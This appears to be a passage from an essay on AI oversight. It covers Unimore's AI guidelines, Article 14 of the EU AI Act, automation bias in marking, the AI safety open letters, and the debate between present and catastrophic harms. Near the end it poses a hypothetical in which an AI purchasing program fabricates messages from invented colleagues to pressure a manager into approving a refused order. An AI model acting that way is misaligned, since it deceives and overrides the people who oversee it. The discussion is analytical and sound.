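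She also does not specify who bears the duty of responsibility. The open letter she signed in November 2023, *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi*, puts much of it on the companies that make the models. The signatories argued that small European firms build products on models they cannot control, so without binding rules for the makers, those firms would carry the whole burden of complying with the law. They considered voluntary codes of conduct insufficient. The guidelines that Unimore adopted in 2026 make users personally responsible for what they do with a system's output. The two positions are compatible, since makers can be responsible for the models and users for how they use them. But users cannot inspect a model's training data, so they can only check its output.

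Cucchiara objects to demonising AI "in modo aprioristico", that is, before looking at the evidence. Someone who studies AI and concludes that it is extremely dangerous hasn't broken the duty not to demonise it. Her remark may be a response to the open letter of March 2023 that asked for a pause in AI development, or to the Italian data protection authority's blocking of ChatGPT at the end of that month. She was writing shortly after the letter but names neither event. Her sentence mentions the right to privacy, which fits the block at least as well as the letter.

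### Who keeps the decision

Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives human oversight a legal meaning for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for marking students or selecting job candidates. Developers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
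- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it, for example with a stop button.

The measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The overseer must be able to do all these things, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to overrule the system.

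Unimore's rules go further, requiring "active participation" and critical control by a human whenever anyone uses AI. They prohibit AI marking that replaces human judgement in exams, theses, scholarships and staff selection. Before a teacher can use marking software even as an aid, the university must assess its impact and approve it, and a person must then supervise it constantly. The same procedure applies to software that monitors students' behaviour during exams.

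The guidelines also ban systems that recognise the emotions of students or staff, except for medical or safety purposes. For example, a lecturer may not use a camera to find out who looks bored. The ban does not cover a camera that detects when a technician has collapsed in a laboratory, because a fall is not an emotion and safety uses are exempt anyway. The exemption matters in Cucchiara's field. The only supervision she mentions in the Macerata abstract is AI monitoring people's physical safety, rather than human oversight of AI.

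AI may not be listed as an author of a research article or a patent, because it has no legal personality or ethical responsibility. If a Unimore mathematician published a proof that a model had found, like OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős conjecture, the mathematician would have to sign it alone and disclose how the model was used. The signature would be misleading about who had the idea, but it would give readers a person who must answer for the proof if a step turned out to be wrong.

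Most of these rules are not unique to Cucchiara's university. The AI Act already bans emotion recognition in education and at work, with the same exceptions. The Università di Macerata's policy leaves important decisions to people, and the Università di Pavia (2026) requires human supervision whenever teachers or students use AI in teaching. Cucchiara said in the Carlino interview excerpted by Zazoom that Unimore had wanted to align with the best European universities. The rules show what she is willing to defend, but they are weak evidence of a philosophy of her own.

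### An examiner who always agrees

Suppose a Unimore teacher has 200 written exams to mark and uses approved software that suggests a mark out of 30 for each. The students have consented, as the guidelines require when someone puts other people's work into an AI system for assessment. The teacher glances at each exam for a few seconds and accepts every suggestion.

The software may comply fully with Article 14, since the teacher could have overruled it at any time. The teacher is probably breaking Unimore's stricter rule, but nobody can tell from a single mark, because an accepted suggestion looks the same whether or not the teacher read the exam.

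A long run of agreement is more informative. If a teacher who marked independently would disagree with the software on 5% of exams, the chance of no disagreement in 20 exams is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. Over 200 exams it is

$$0.95^{200} \approx 0.000035$$

or about one in 28,000. Either the software is much better than assumed, or the teacher isn't marking independently.

Evidence from medicine suggests that even people who look at each case can lose their independent judgment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. After ten scans with correct suggestions, the radiologists rated 40 more, 12 of them with incorrect suggestions.

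| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Marking an exam is a different task, and a teacher who wrote the questions may be harder to sway. But the suggestions in the experiment were wrong 30% of the time, and software that makes fewer mistakes would give a teacher less reason to stay alert.

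If a student asks why an answer earned 24 and not 27, a teacher who hasn't really read it has no reasons to give, so accepting the software's mark shouldn't count as human judgement of the student's work. The teacher may still have good reason to trust the software. If its marks match those of an expert panel more closely than the teacher's do, overruling it would make the results worse. Trusting it would then be a judgement about the software, though not about any particular exam.

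Unimore could ask teachers to enter their own mark before they see the software's suggestion, or occasionally insert a wrong suggestion to see whether they catch it. The first option is safer, but it removes most of the time saving, which is presumably the reason for using the software.

### Three appeals and no answer from Cucchiara

Since ChatGPT's release, three public appeals have raised the question of whether people will keep control over much more powerful AI systems. That question is harder to settle than who makes the final decision on a student's mark, which a university can decide.

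The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter on 29 March 2023, according to AI Italia's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Talia, a professor at the University of Calabria and one of the Italian signatories, warned in the news article *L'appello di Musk e mille esperti* that AI could escape its creators' control.

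On 30 May 2023, the US-based Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The call of October 2025, reproduced in *Allarme AI 800 figure di spicco chiedono di fermare la superintelligenza*, went further than a pause. It demanded a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

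Cucchiara seems to have made no public statement about any of the three petitions. She could still have signed one. Her silence is not evidence of what she thinks, because researchers may not comment on a petition for many reasons, including that no journalist asked them to.

The closest Cucchiara comes to a position on catastrophic risk is the open letter of November 2023, whose signatories mention "existential risks for democracy, science and work". In debates about AI, "existential risk" usually means the risk that humanity dies out or never recovers from a catastrophe. The letter applies the term to institutions and jobs, and only as one of several long-term effects that are hard to assess. Two of Cucchiara's co-signatories, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had also signed the pause letter and the extinction statement. But the November letter proposed binding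 rules on generative models, which someone who finds the idea of AI causing human extinction absurd could also support.

### Present harms against speculative ones

Others have criticized the appeals. In *Becker*, an interview with the Italian newspaper Domani around the time of a festival in Modena, the American writer Adam Becker argues that fear of a superintelligence has no scientific basis and distracts from harm that AI is already doing. L'Indipendente's *L'ipocrisia del «rischio di estinzione» denunciato dai boss dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2023) makes a similar complaint about the extinction statement, and its *Numerose figure pubbliche chiedono di bandire la superintelligenza artificiale* (2025) calls the concerns behind the October appeal premature, if not misleading.

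The argument is roughly that present harms should come first because politicians and the public have limited attention. Present harms such as deepfakes have identifiable victims, so a government can see whether a law is helping. Nobody has observed a catastrophe caused by AI, so nobody can check whether a measure against one works. A company that warns of its product's future power may also benefit if regulators look away from its present faults.

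Cucchiara has mostly talked about current issues, such as synthetic images, theses and researchers' pay. She doesn't seem to have argued that these should take priority over catastrophic risks, so that argument shouldn't be attributed to her.

Bengio replies by asking whether you would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing, a question that Creatori di Futuro's *Il monito di Yoshua Bengio, tra i padri dell'intelligenza artificiale* uses as a headline. His point is that a large enough harm deserves attention even if it is unlikely. A 1% chance of losing eight billion people means 80 million deaths on average. After such a loss, it would also be too late to learn from the mistake, whereas a government can amend a bad law on deepfakes.

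However, airlines know their crash rates from millions of flights, and AI has no such record. If the chance is one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the expected number of deaths falls to 8,000, and many present harms look more urgent. Staying on the ground can also be dangerous, and a patient who will die without treatment abroad might accept a 10% risk of crashing. So the disagreement is largely about a probability that nobody can yet measure.

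One argument for worrying about catastrophe doesn't depend on an estimate of its probability. If AI systems have caused no catastrophe mainly because they aren't capable enough, the risk will grow as they improve, unless safeguards improve as well. A system could do great damage while pursuing a task that a person gave it, even if sceptics are right that skill at one task, such as proving theorems, doesn't bring any wish to escape human control.

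The oversight Article 14 describes would help little there. Its list deals mostly with overseers who misunderstand a system or trust it too much, as the examiner did. Suppose instead that a company lets an AI program handle its purchases, and a manager has to approve every large order. If the manager refuses one, a program still trying to complete it could send messages from invented colleagues who urge approval. Even a careful manager might give in, and a stop button wouldn't help until the manager noticed that the colleagues didn't exist.

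In an interview with Leccese (2026), *IA sempre più potente, l'umanità è a rischio?*, the Italian computer scientist Federico Cerutti argues that slowing the AI race is possible and discusses the risks that grow when AI makes decisions without humans. A slower pace would give regulators time to work out how to oversee a system that works against its overseer.
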